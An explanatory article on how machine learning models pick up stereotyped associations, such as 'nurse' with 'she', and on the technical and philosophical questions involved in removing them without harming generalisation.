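# Removing unwanted learned associations from AI models without harming generalisation

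## How a model learns associations from data

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. From these examples it learns associations, which are tendencies to treat one thing as evidence of another. The model needs most of these associations to work. For example, the word "diabetes" is good evidence that a text is about medicine. Some associations are stereotypes, in which the model links a trait to a social group and applies it to individuals because they belong to that group. Researchers have spent about a decade looking for ways to remove stereotypes from a model without damaging the rest of what it has learned. This is difficult because the model learns stereotypes in the same way as it learns useful associations.

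In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) used biographies from the web to build several models that predict a person's profession from a short biography. They illustrate the task with an invented nurse, Nancy Lee. The model does not receive the opening sentence, which gives her profession, and has to predict "nurse" from the rest, which includes a degree from Lehigh University, experience with weight loss surgery and diabetes, and the pronoun "she". The medical terms are evidence of her profession. The pronoun is also statistical evidence, because most nurses are women, and a model that trains on enough biographies learns to use it.

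### Training and generalisation

A model's parameters, also called weights, are numbers that determine which output it produces for a given input. In the simplest model that De-Arteaga and colleagues built, every word in the vocabulary has one weight for each profession. For each profession, the model adds up the weights of the words in a biography, then turns the totals into probabilities. If "she" has a large positive weight for "nurse", the model has learned to associate nurses with women, and anyone can find that association by looking up a single number. A large neural network has billions of weights, and the same association may be spread over many of them.

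Training sets the model's weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the right answer for Nancy Lee is "nurse" and the model gives it a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61; at 60% it is 0.51, and it approaches zero as the probability approaches 100%. The training program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the average loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times, without anyone choosing by hand which features the network ends up using. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as adjusting the strength of connections when the model makes mistakes.

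A made-up example shows how this produces the association. Suppose the training data contain biographies of 100 nurses, 90 of which use "she", and 100 surgeons, 15 of which use "she". A model that ignores the text does best by assigning each profession a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses only the pronoun does best by assigning "nurse" a probability of 86% when the pronoun is "she" (90 cases out of 105) and 11% when it is "he" (10 out of 95), which lowers the average loss to 0.38. If this model always names the likelier profession, it is right about 175 of the 200 people, and the 25 it gets wrong are all male nurses or female surgeons.

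Real biographies contain better evidence of a person's occupation than pronouns do. The pronoun adds less when a model can use more of that evidence, but it still has an effect. The simplest model in *Bias in Bios* recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons.

Developers want a model to generalise, which means performing well on examples it has not seen. A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee this, since a model could reach it by memorising them. Developers therefore estimate generalisation by testing the model on examples held back from training. In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Johnson explains training and testing with a program that tells skis from snowboards by length and width. In training, the program stores labelled objects as points on a chart. In testing, it places a new object on the chart and gives it the most common label among the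 five nearest points. If those are four snowboards and one ski, it answers "snowboard". This works as long as new objects follow the same pattern as the old ones.

Held-back examples may not reveal an unwanted association, because they usually come from the same source as the training examples, whereas a model in use can be given data from elsewhere. This difference is called distribution shift. In one of Johnson's examples, a programmer wants to predict who is good with computers and collects data at a local library, on a day when high-school students are there to teach social media to residents of an assisted living facility. The sample has too many tech-savvy teenagers and too many old people who struggle with computers. A model trained on it will learn too strong a link between age and skill, and held-back examples from the same afternoon will seem to confirm that link. The error will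 show only when the model is used on the general population.

The pronoun model behaves the same way. It should again be right about 87.5% of the time on new biographies from its original source. At a hospital where half the nurses and half the surgeons are men, it is no more accurate than chance. The measured loss of accuracy from removing an association therefore depends on the test data.

### Representations and directions

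A model that gives each word a separate weight cannot encode the relationship between "nurse" and "caregiver". Most language systems therefore begin by turning each word into a list of numbers, called its representation. A word's representation is also called a word vector or word embedding.

Suppose a model represents each word with just two numbers, with "man" at (1, 0), "woman" at (−1, 0), "king" at (1, 1) and "queen" at (−1, 1). Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives (2, 0), and so does subtracting "queen" from "king". This shared difference is a direction along which gender varies while royalty stays the same. It also means that king − man + woman equals (−1, 1), which is "queen". If "nurse" is at (−0.6, 0), it lies well towards the female side, although nothing in the definition of a nurse requires this.

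Real word vectors have around 300 unlabelled numbers, and the gender direction combines many of them. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) describes the usual way to find it, which comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues. The method subtracts the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", then measures how far any other word lies along the resulting direction. The same arithmetic that returns "queen" can also return stereotypes. A widely used set of vectors completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Gender also shows in which words are close together. Gonen and Goldberg point out that "nurse" is close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which have similar social associations.

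The positions come from counting which words occur together. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation, which starts with a ratio for each pair of words. This is the probability that both words appear in the same short stretch of text, divided by the probability expected if they were unrelated. If "nurse" appears in one stretch in 1,000 and "she" in one in 50, they would share one stretch in 50,000 by chance. If they actually share one in 10,000, the ratio is 5. The embedding method then finds vectors such that the product of each pair is as close as possible to that pair's ratio or, with better results, to the logarithm of that ratio.

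Each vector has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has words, so the vectors cannot store every pair of words separately. They keep the strongest patterns, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Korchinski and colleagues model each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not, each with its own independent effect on the surrounding words. They prove that under this assumption the attributes become directions and that, in the logarithmic version, the king and queen arithmetic holds exactly. Real language does not fit the assumption perfectly, but analogy tests on vectors from Wikipedia follow the theory's main predictions.

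The theory also explains why analogies survive when researchers delete from the corpus the word pairs that exemplify them, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". The direction behind an analogy depends on how thousands of other words co-occur. For the same reason, cleaning up training data by deleting the sentences that put "nurse" next to "she" may leave much of the association in place.

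### The word embedding association test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) was the founding demonstration that word vectors hold human stereotypes. It builds on the implicit association test, a psychological experiment that times people while they sort words into paired categories. People respond faster when a pairing fits an association they already have. For example, most are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words than when insects are.

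Word vectors have no reaction times, so Caliskan and colleagues used cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. Their word embedding association test takes two sets of target words, such as male and female first names, and two sets of attribute words, such as career words ("salary", "office") and family words ("parents", "wedding"). Each name's score is its average similarity to the career words minus its average similarity to the family words. The effect size is the male names' average score minus the female names' average score, divided by the standard deviation of all the names' scores. To judge whether chance could explain the gap between the two averages, the test pools the names, recalculates the gap for every way of dividing them into two equal groups (12,870 ways for two sets of eight names), and finds the share of divisions that give a larger gap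 than the real one.

The researchers used a ready-made set of word vectors called GloVe, which its makers had computed from 840 billion words of web text by counting how often words appeared within ten words of each other. Because the researchers did not train the vectors themselves, they had little room to tune the outcome. The table shows six of their comparisons beside the original results in people.

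| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 (32 people) | 1.50 |
| European-American names, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 (26 people) | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 (about 39,000 people) | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male terms, female terms | 0.82 (about 28,000 people) | 1.06 |
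| Science, arts | Male terms, female terms | 1.47 (91 people) | 1.24 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 (about 43,000 people) | 1.21 |

By convention, an effect size above 0.8 is large, and the vectors contained every association that the researchers tested. The two columns of results are not on a common scale, as Caliskan and colleagues warn, because the subjects in one are people and in the other are words. The figure of 1.81 for careers and families therefore does not show that the vectors are more sexist than the public. Some of the word lists are short, and the researchers could use only those human tests for which suitable lists existed. The result does not depend on GloVe, however. Caliskan and colleagues again found large and statistically significant effects when they repeated the tests with word2vec, another embedding method, on vectors from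 Google News.

They then measured how strongly the vectors for 50 occupations, including "nurse" and "surgeon", were associated with female terms, and compared this with the share of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90, so the association between "nurse" and "she" was a fairly accurate record of who works as a nurse. The same set of vectors also associated flowers with pleasant words and African-American names with unpleasant ones, and a developer cannot tell from the numbers alone which of these associations to remove. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan proposed treating biases as part of the language and deciding explicitly which are acceptable, instead of trying to remove them.

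The test examines vectors, not decisions. To connect the two, Caliskan and colleagues argued that a simple program that rates the mood of a sentence by adding up word scores would rate it lower when an African-American name replaced a European-American one. The surgeon figures from *Bias in Bios* are more direct evidence, since they come from counting the people whose profession a model got wrong.

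### From word vectors to language models

GloVe is now outdated. It gives each word one fixed vector, whereas a large language model computes a new representation for every word from the text around it. Later sections cover how current models behave. Developers build these models in stages. Pretraining trains a model on a very large and varied body of data, usually to predict the next piece of text, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as biographies labelled with each person's profession. Post-training covers all the work that turns a base model into a usable product, including fine-tuning and methods that reward outputs people prefer.

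Word co-occurrence still shapes how larger models represent words. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words close together in a taxonomy tend to occur together in text. They derive from this that the strongest directions in a set of word vectors should separate broad classes, such as animals from plants, and that weaker directions should separate narrower ones, such as birds from fish. They found this pattern in word2vec vectors and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, uses to score candidate next words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived from co-occurrence statistics that the months of the year should lie on a circle, and found that circle in both word vectors and large language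 models. In their word vectors, the circle persisted even after they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. Neither paper examines stereotypes, but the mechanism they describe is not specific to months or animals, and the pairing of "nurse" with "she" is also a regularity in which words occur together.

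## Why learning needs inductive bias, and how that bias carries stereotypes

Many different patterns can fit the same set of examples but lead to different predictions about new ones. If a body of text regularly pairs "nurse" with "she", for example, that pairing alone does not determine what a model should predict about the next nurse. A learner needs some way of choosing among the patterns, and computer scientists call whatever makes the choice its inductive bias, using "bias" in a neutral sense. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) distinguish inductive bias from historical bias, meaning unwanted patterns in the world that even perfectly collected data will record. They conclude that the biases involved in building a model may or may not affect how it treats social groups, and that the effect can be good or bad.

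### Mitchell's argument

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that a learner with no preference among the rules that fit its data cannot predict anything it has not already seen. For example, an employer might record three yes/no facts about each worker: whether the worker has a certain skill, belongs to group A rather than group B, and applied online. These allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of worker. A rule for predicting who does the job well must answer yes or no for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The employer has results for four of the eight kinds.

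| Has the skill | In group A | Applied online | Does the job well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |

Each example halves the number of rules that fit, so four examples cut 256 rules to 16. Mitchell called the set of remaining rules the version space. Here it contains one rule for each of the 16 ways of assigning yes or no to the four kinds of worker the employer has not seen. For any one of those kinds, such as a skilled member of group B who applied online, eight rules give yes and eight give no, so a majority vote among the rules would tie. Even after seven examples, two rules remain, and they give opposite answers for the eighth kind of worker.

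*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) notes that a learner could avoid all preference by only repeating the examples it has seen, but it would then be unable to predict new cases. Mitchell listed several things a learner could use to choose between generalisations that fit its examples equally well, including factual knowledge of the subject, knowledge of where the data came from, and a preference for simple rules.

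A preference for simple rules cuts the 16 candidates for the employer's data to two. Suppose the learner considers only rules that depend on at most one of the three facts. There are eight of these: always yes, always no, and two for each fact. Only two of the eight fit the table, namely "workers with the skill do well" and "workers in group A do well". The learner cannot use simplicity to choose between them, because they are equally simple.

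The philosophical problem is much older than machine learning. In 1748 David Hume pointed out that nobody can justify the belief that past patterns will continue without relying on that same belief. Nelson Goodman added in 1954 that, even if past patterns do continue, someone still has to say which ones. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit all the evidence, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

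### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a family of results, called the no-free-lunch theorems, that generalise the tied vote. In the employer's case, if all 256 rules are equally likely to be the true one, every learning algorithm has an expected accuracy of exactly 50% on the kinds of worker it has not seen, so an algorithm that predicts the opposite of every pattern in the data does as well on average as one that follows the patterns.

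Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that this result proves only that no algorithm working from data alone can succeed in every situation. For each one, there is a situation in which it fails and another algorithm would have succeeded. People often read the result as proof that no learning algorithm is better than any other, but that reading depends on treating all the rules as equally likely. This amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones, and under that assumption every algorithm does equally badly.

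Wolpert argues that anyone who trusts an algorithm must rely on some assumption about which rules are likely. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) extends this to scientists, whose habit of testing hypotheses on held-back data must also correspond to such an assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has given no reason to start from equal likelihoods. They add that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that a person has chosen, and that theorists can prove good performance relative to that set. On this account, a developer chooses at least part of the inductive bias and can change it, which matters for anyone who hopes to remove a stereotype.

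Real data are also much more structured than the random data in the theorem. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Random data almost never have a short program. At most about one in a million random strings of bits can be shortened by 21 bits or more. The researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels in ordinary image and table datasets, and most of the labels took up far less space than random ones would. A learner that favours simple patterns therefore has an advantage on a wide range of real problems.

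### From inductive bias to stereotypes

The argument that inductive bias carries stereotypes adds three premises to Mitchell's:

1. Learning needs an inductive bias.
2. The useful biases favour patterns that are simple, smooth or frequent.
3. Data about people contain patterns of this kind about social groups.
4. Nothing inside the data marks those patterns as unwanted.

If all four hold, the process that finds useful patterns will also find stereotypes, and nobody has to put them there.

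There is good evidence that neural networks prefer simple solutions. Goldblum and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to continue sequences of numbers, and it gave simple sequences exponentially higher probability than complex ones. Untrained language models with random weights also favoured simple sequences, so the preference does not come only from human text. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang and Dziugaite (2023) connect this preference to unwanted associations. They distinguish a core feature, which determines the right answer, from a spurious feature, which goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. A network that prefers simple solutions is highly prone to learning spurious features, because these are often simpler. In an example from Hellström and colleagues, photographs of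 snowmobiles usually contain snow, so a program that learns to look for snow will have trouble recognising a snowmobile indoors.

The nearest-neighbour program from the previous section, which sorted skis from snowboards, depends entirely on the pattern being smooth, meaning that similar cases have similar answers. Johnson applies the same program to people by placing them on a line according to age, each labelled "good with computers" or "bad with computers". If four of the five people closest in age to a 72-year-old woman are labelled "bad", the program labels her "bad" too. Its code only calculates distances and contains no statement that old people are bad with computers, yet the program behaves exactly as if it had that stereotype as a rule. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit". Deleting age from the data may not remove it, because other facts that correlate with age can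 act as proxies.

Johnson describes three ways the data could have acquired this pattern. The programmer may have collected an unrepresentative sample, as in the library example. The person labelling the data may have been prejudiced, and marked capable old people as bad with computers. Or the sample and the labels may both be accurate, because the pattern exists in society, possibly as a result of past discrimination. Any one of these is enough to make the third premise true, but better data collection can correct only the first two. The association between "nurse" and "she" is largely of the third kind, given how closely word vectors track the share of women in each occupation.

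The employer's table illustrates the fourth premise. Its first two columns are identical, so swapping the headings "Has the skill" and "In group A" would not change any entry. No calculation on the entries alone could therefore determine which column is the core feature. The employer can tell because they know from outside the data what the job involves.

A learner may combine the two rules instead of choosing one. Suppose a simple model gives each fact a weight, starts all the weights at zero, and codes yes as +1 and no as −1. Skill and group have the same value in every example, so each training step changes their weights by the same amount. If both weights reach 2, a skilled member of group A gets a total of 4, which means a 98% probability of doing the job well. An equally skilled member of group B gets 2 − 2 = 0, or 50%. The model has learned that skill matters but still rates the second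 worker far lower, because training gave equal weight to two facts that always matched in the examples.

Yang and Dziugaite prove that, early in training, a network's outputs separate examples with a spurious feature from those without it. This gives some reason to doubt the fourth premise, because it suggests that a developer could find spurious features without being told what they are. But the method detects features by how easily the network learns them. A core feature that was just as simple would presumably show up just as early, and someone would still have to decide which of the two to keep.

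### Choosing a better bias

None of this shows that a model has to be prejudiced. Waters and Honenberger object that the need for some inductive bias does not justify any particular one. They point out that the version space always contains at least one rule that gets every new case wrong, and that a learner that adopted it would do no better than one that refused to predict, and possibly worse. In the employer's example, if skill determines performance, such a rule is "workers in group A do well", which is right about the four kinds of worker in the table and wrong about the other four. It is also as simple as the true rule, so a general preference for simplicity would not rule it out.

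How well a bias works depends on where the learner uses it. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives the example of human vision, which interprets shading by assuming that light comes from above. This works because the sun is usually overhead. A deep-sea creature whose light came from cracks in the sea floor would need the opposite assumption. Johnson compares this with an imaginary program, MatGPT, which assesses applicants to a mathematics course by their similarity to past students who went on to successful careers. Most of those students were men, so the program rejects a female applicant. Its assumption fits a past in which few women had the chance to succeed. If the course and the profession change, the assumption becomes misleading, just as the assumption built into human vision is misleading when light comes from below.

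Another remedy is to collect examples in which the two cues do not coincide. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapts an experiment from psychology to find out when this works. Each object has a colour and a shape, and belongs to one of two invented categories, "dax" and "fep". In the "cue conflict" condition, colour and shape coincide in every training example, as skill and group do in the employer's table. The learner then has to classify an object with the colour of one category and the shape of the other, and its answer depends only on its inductive bias. People tend to classify it by shape.

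In a second condition, partial exposure, the learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple circle and a purple diamond both labelled "fep", and must then label a green circle. A learner that looks for the simplest rule that fits the examples concludes that shape does not matter, since both shapes can be "fep", and answers "dax". A learner that compares the new object with stored examples remains undecided, because the green circle shares its colour with the one "dax", shares its shape with one "fep", and has nothing in common with the purple diamond.

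In the employer's case, the extra example would be an unskilled member of group A who does the job badly. This eliminates the group rule, which is enough for the first kind of learner. The second kind would still be uncertain about skilled members of group B until it had seen some. Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks tend to compare new cases with examples they have seen, and that they learn some features more easily than others. More varied data can therefore separate the cues, but a network may need to see the missing combinations, which are often rare, such as male nurses.

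Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, go further and tentatively propose that developers should choose biases on purpose, for example by selecting training data that represent ethically desirable behaviour, instead of aiming for a neutrality they think is unattainable. They do not test this proposal, but it agrees with Mitchell's point that a person has to supply the information needed to break a tie between skill and group.

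### When a model exaggerates the pattern

So far the worry has been that a model copies a pattern from its data. Some models make the pattern stronger, which researchers call bias amplification. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, demonstrated it with a program that looks at a photograph and names both the activity and the person doing it. They measured the gender skew of an activity as a simple share:

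share of women = images with a woman ÷ (images with a woman + images with a man)

For cooking, this share was about 67% in the training images and 84% in the program's predictions for new images. Amplification is the predicted share minus the training share, here about 17 percentage points. Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. The average rose to 7.2 points for activities in which at least 70% of the people in the training images were of one gender. For serving, men made up 40% of the people in the training images and 12% in the predictions.

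The simplest cause of bias amplification is that the program has to give a single answer. If an image is too blurred to show who is cooking, and 67% of cooks are women, then "woman" is the best guess every time, so the share of cooks labelled as women rises from 67% to 100%. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) calculates the size of this effect for two classes whose features follow bell curves. When one class makes up three quarters of the cases, and the averages of the two classes are only half a standard deviation apart, the most accurate possible classifier names the larger class about 99% of the time. Reducing this kind of amplification makes the predictions less accurate.

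Leino and colleagues also found a kind of bias that can be removed without losing accuracy. They generated artificial data with two equally common classes. Each class had one strong feature that indicated it, and a large number of weak, noisy features all indicated the first class. The ideal classifier gives the weak features very small weights and predicts the two classes equally often. Classifiers trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights described in the previous section, gave the weak features too much weight when there were few training examples. Each error was small, but because the weak features all favoured the first class, the errors together made the classifiers predict that class too often. This effect shrank as the researchers added training data.

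Leino and colleagues found the weak features that the model relied on too much and deleted them. On an image network that predicted whether people in celebrity photographs would be labelled "attractive", this removed 95% of the excess predictions without reducing accuracy. They measured how often a model predicts a class, not how it treats men and women within that class, so their result does not directly explain the cooking images. It does show that some of the exaggeration comes from the training procedure and serves no purpose.

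Having to give one answer cannot fully explain the results for images either. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020) found that, in the same activity task, most of the skewed activities were already more skewed in the model's predicted probabilities than in the training data. It suggests overfitting as a cause, meaning that the model had fitted its training examples too closely and become too confident. In controlled experiments, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that amplification varied with a model's accuracy, size and overconfidence and with the amount of training data. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class the model was supposed to predict. A model that prefers simple patterns would be expected to behave this way, since it would use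 the easier cue in place of the harder one.

Zhao and colleagues' measure does not distinguish between two kinds of error, as *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) illustrates with keyboards. Men made up 70% of the people pictured with a keyboard in the data and 83% in the predictions. The model could be wrongly predicting a keyboard when the person is a man, or wrongly predicting that a person with a keyboard is a man. In this case, the error seemed to be in the gender predictions. A developer needs to know which error it is because the two occur in different parts of the model.

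### Amplification in text and image generators

Models that generate text can also amplify bias in their training data. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared the language model OLMo 7B with its public training text. The base model under-represented women across various occupations even more than the text did. In the version also trained on examples of following instructions, bias was less closely linked to the skew in the original text, so later stages of training can undo some of the exaggeration from pretraining.

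For image generators, much of the evidence is harder to interpret. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) defines amplification as a shift away from the proportions in the training data, and treats it separately from stereotyping. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) warn that some studies instead compare generated images with real-world statistics, a comparison that cannot show whether a model exaggerated its data or copied them. They also cite Seshadri and colleagues, who studied Stable Diffusion. Its training captions were detailed, but the test prompts were short and did not mention gender. Much of the apparent amplification disappeared when Seshadri and colleagues accounted for this difference, though some remained.

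In their own experiments, Roos and colleagues varied the settings that people choose when they generate an image with a diffusion model. This type of model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The user can set how closely the image must follow the prompt and how much fresh noise to add along the way. Changing these settings, but not the trained model, strengthened or weakened the link between the requested subject and the attribute that usually went with it in the training data. An amplification figure for an image generator therefore describes the model and its settings together, and changing the settings can reduce some of the skew without retraining.

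Amplification can also accumulate if one model's output becomes training data for the next. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) simulated this with the activity images that Zhao and colleagues used. In female-leaning activities, women made up 70% of the people in the original data and 90% in the first model's predictions. The researchers then added new images in rounds, let the model label 80% of them, and retrained it each time. After 16 rounds, the model predicted a woman 97% of the time. When it labelled only half of the new images, the figure was still 95%, and male-leaning activities became more male over the same period.

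## Which associations count as unwanted

A model that exaggerates patterns in its training data is at fault on almost any view, but one that reproduces them accurately is harder to judge. For example, most nurses are women, so a model that links "nurse" with "she" has learned something true. Whether a developer should remove the link depends partly on facts about nurses and partly on how a model ought to treat people, which is a moral question that cannot be answered from the data.

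### Five associations that look alike

The table separates five associations that can look the same in a model's numbers but call for different treatment.

| Association | Example | What makes it one |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional link | "Grandmother" and "she" | It follows from what the word means |
| True base rate | "Nurse" and "she" | It holds in the population, with exceptions |
| False generalisation | The exaggerated link between age and computer skill in the library sample | It holds in the data but not in the population |
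| Spurious feature | Snow in photographs of snowmobiles | It goes with the right answer but does not determine it |
| Proxy | A person's postcode and their race | An innocuous feature carries information about a sensitive attribute |

A developer needs different evidence to identify each kind of association. A dictionary is enough to confirm that a grandmother is female. A workforce survey shows whether most nurses are women, and a representative sample of old people would expose the error in the library data. For a spurious feature, the developer can ask whether the right answer would change if the feature did, as a snowmobile is still a snowmobile without snow. For a proxy, the developer can check how well the postcode predicts race.

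The rows overlap, so an association can be accurate and still be a poor basis for a decision. In the biography of Nancy Lee, the pronoun "she" reflects a true base rate, but it is also a spurious feature, because a male nurse with the same career would still be a nurse. If the developer deleted the pronouns, membership of a women's sports club could act as a proxy for them.

How much removal harms a model also depends on the association. Correcting a false generalisation should make a model more accurate on the general population, while removing the link between "grandmother" and "she" would make it worse at English. Removing a base rate does the most harm when the model has little other evidence.

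### Four hard cases

Suppose 90% of nurses are women and a model must fill the gap in "The nurse said that ... was tired". If it always writes "she", it is right nine times in ten, and every error concerns a man. But the sentence contains no evidence of the nurse's gender, and the model could write "they". Translating the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" into English raises the same problem, because it does not specify whether the doctor is a man or a woman. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, cite Google Translate's solution, which is to offer both English versions and let the user choose. With either remedy, the model can keep the base rate, which it still needs if a user asks what share of nurses are women.

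In medicine, ignoring a base rate can harm the patient. If a disease affects 1 in 1,000 people of one ancestry and 1 in 10,000 of another, and a test for it gives the right result 99% of the time, then a patient who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease if they are from the first group and about a 1% chance if they are from the second. A model that ignored ancestry would give both patients the same estimate, which would be wrong for at least one of them. Ancestry may itself be a proxy for the genetic variants that cause the disease, in which case it adds little if a doctor can test for those variants directly.

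When a user asks for a picture of a historical group, the ethnicity of its members is usually a matter of fact. Wang and colleagues mention the "racially diverse Nazis" generated by Google's Gemini, and found that Gemini also recommended the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. A request for a picture of "a doctor" is different, because doctors come from every ethnic group and the user has not specified one. A developer who wants more variety in pictures of doctors should not remove every association between roles and ethnicities, because some of those associations are historically accurate.

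The fourth case is a filter that checks online comments for abuse. If many of the training comments that contain the word "Muslim" are attacks on Muslims, the filter may learn to treat the word itself as evidence of abuse. The word is then a spurious feature, and the filter will flag a harmless comment in which someone mentions being Muslim. One remedy is to require the same verdict whichever group a comment names. But Wang and colleagues argue that calling a Muslim a terrorist is more harmful than calling an atheist one, because it repeats a stereotype. Relative harm matters to moderators because they usually decide how far to escalate a comment as well as whether to delete it. On this view, the identity term may affect the verdict, but only in combination with the rest of the sentence.

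### Kelly's symmetry standard

People could agree on all the facts in these cases and still disagree about whether the model is biased. The philosopher Thomas Kelly's account in *Bias* (2022) explains why. He treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. In typical cases the standard is symmetry, which means treating like cases alike. A biased coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails, and a biased admissions policy breaks it between equally qualified applicants of different races.

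An unbiased policy may still prefer better-qualified applicants. The review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the requirement is to treat *relevantly* similar cases similarly, and that someone has to decide which similarities are relevant. The review also objects that Kelly's general definition is too broad. A basketball referee who keeps making the same wrong call, equally often against both teams, departs from the rules systematically but seems incompetent rather than biased. A symmetry test handles this example better, because the referee treats the two teams alike.

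Waters and Honenberger apply the symmetry account to AI. They distinguish error bias, in which a model fails to match the world, from inequality bias, in which it treats people in different groups differently. (They also describe process bias, a departure from some ideal way of reasoning.) The standards behind error bias and inequality bias can conflict, as in the example of the unnamed nurse. A model that gives "she" a probability of 90% matches the workforce but gives male nurses a much lower score than female ones, while a model that gives "she" 50% treats them equally but misrepresents the workforce. No probability meets both standards unless half of all nurses are men. Calling the model "biased" is therefore uninformative unless the speaker names a standard, and Waters and Honenberger recommend also explaining whether breaking it is undesirable in that context.

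In *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly argues that a person whose thinking works perfectly can still be biased because of their social environment, and that rationality sometimes requires bias. A model that learns accurately from records of an unequal society would be biased in a similar way.

Other philosophers disagree about how widely the word "bias" should apply. Johnson uses it in a neutral sense, close to Mitchell's inductive bias. Kelly (2025) replies in *In Defense of Bias* that many typical cases of bias are not best understood this way. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against Kelly's own use of a neutral sense alongside the critical one. Whoever is right about the word, a developer still has to choose a standard for which associations count as unwanted.

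### Whether outputs may depend on group membership

Many fairness tests use the rule that a model's output should never vary with group membership. The tester changes only the group in a prompt and counts any change in the output as bias. This rule is easy to apply to thousands of prompts. Developers also don't have to decide which group differences are legitimate, a choice that could permit discrimination if they made it badly. In lending, the rule prevents a model from penalising an individual for their group's record.

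Treating everyone alike produces strange results outside decisions like hiring and lending. Wang and colleagues note that DiscrimEval, a test that covers hiring and loans, also includes decisions about whom to date. A model passes only if it treats the other person's age and gender as irrelevant. Similarly, Waters and Honenberger describe a financial questionnaire that is worse for treating everyone alike, because it asks US citizens about their green cards, which only non-citizens hold.

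A second position permits associations that reflect accurate statistics, because ignoring those statistics leads to mistakes. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, illustrates this with a problem from a CIA handbook. A pilot who identifies planes correctly 80% of the time reports an attack by a Cambodian fighter, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. Out of 100 planes, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. Only 12 of the 29 planes (41%) that the pilot calls Cambodian would therefore be Cambodian. Most people give a much higher estimate, often around 80%, because they overlook the base rate.

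Gendler compares this with an incident from 1995. The historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few black members, and nearly all of its attendants were black men, so her guess took account of the base rate. But Franklin was wearing a suit, and all the attendants wore uniforms. For anyone who had noticed this, the probability that he was an attendant was close to zero, whatever the base rate. Anyone who uses statistics for the sake of accuracy therefore has reason to drop them when there is better evidence about the individual.

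An accurate association may still be unwanted, even when there is no better evidence. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes whether a statistic is accurate from whether we can legitimately project it onto new cases. "Most nurses are women" is accurate for the United States but a bad guide at a hospital where half the nurses are men.

A third position is that using an accurate statistic can still wrong the person it concerns. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu discusses Spencer, a waiter who expects a black diner to tip less than a white one and cites studies that support this on average. Spencer, by his own account, bears no ill will. Basu assumes that he still seems to wrong the diner, and tries to explain why. Some readers may reject this assumption, but it captures a common reaction. In *Radical moral encroachment* (2019), Basu proposes that a belief needs stronger evidence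 when the moral stakes are higher, and that these stakes include the risk of wronging someone by what one believes about them.

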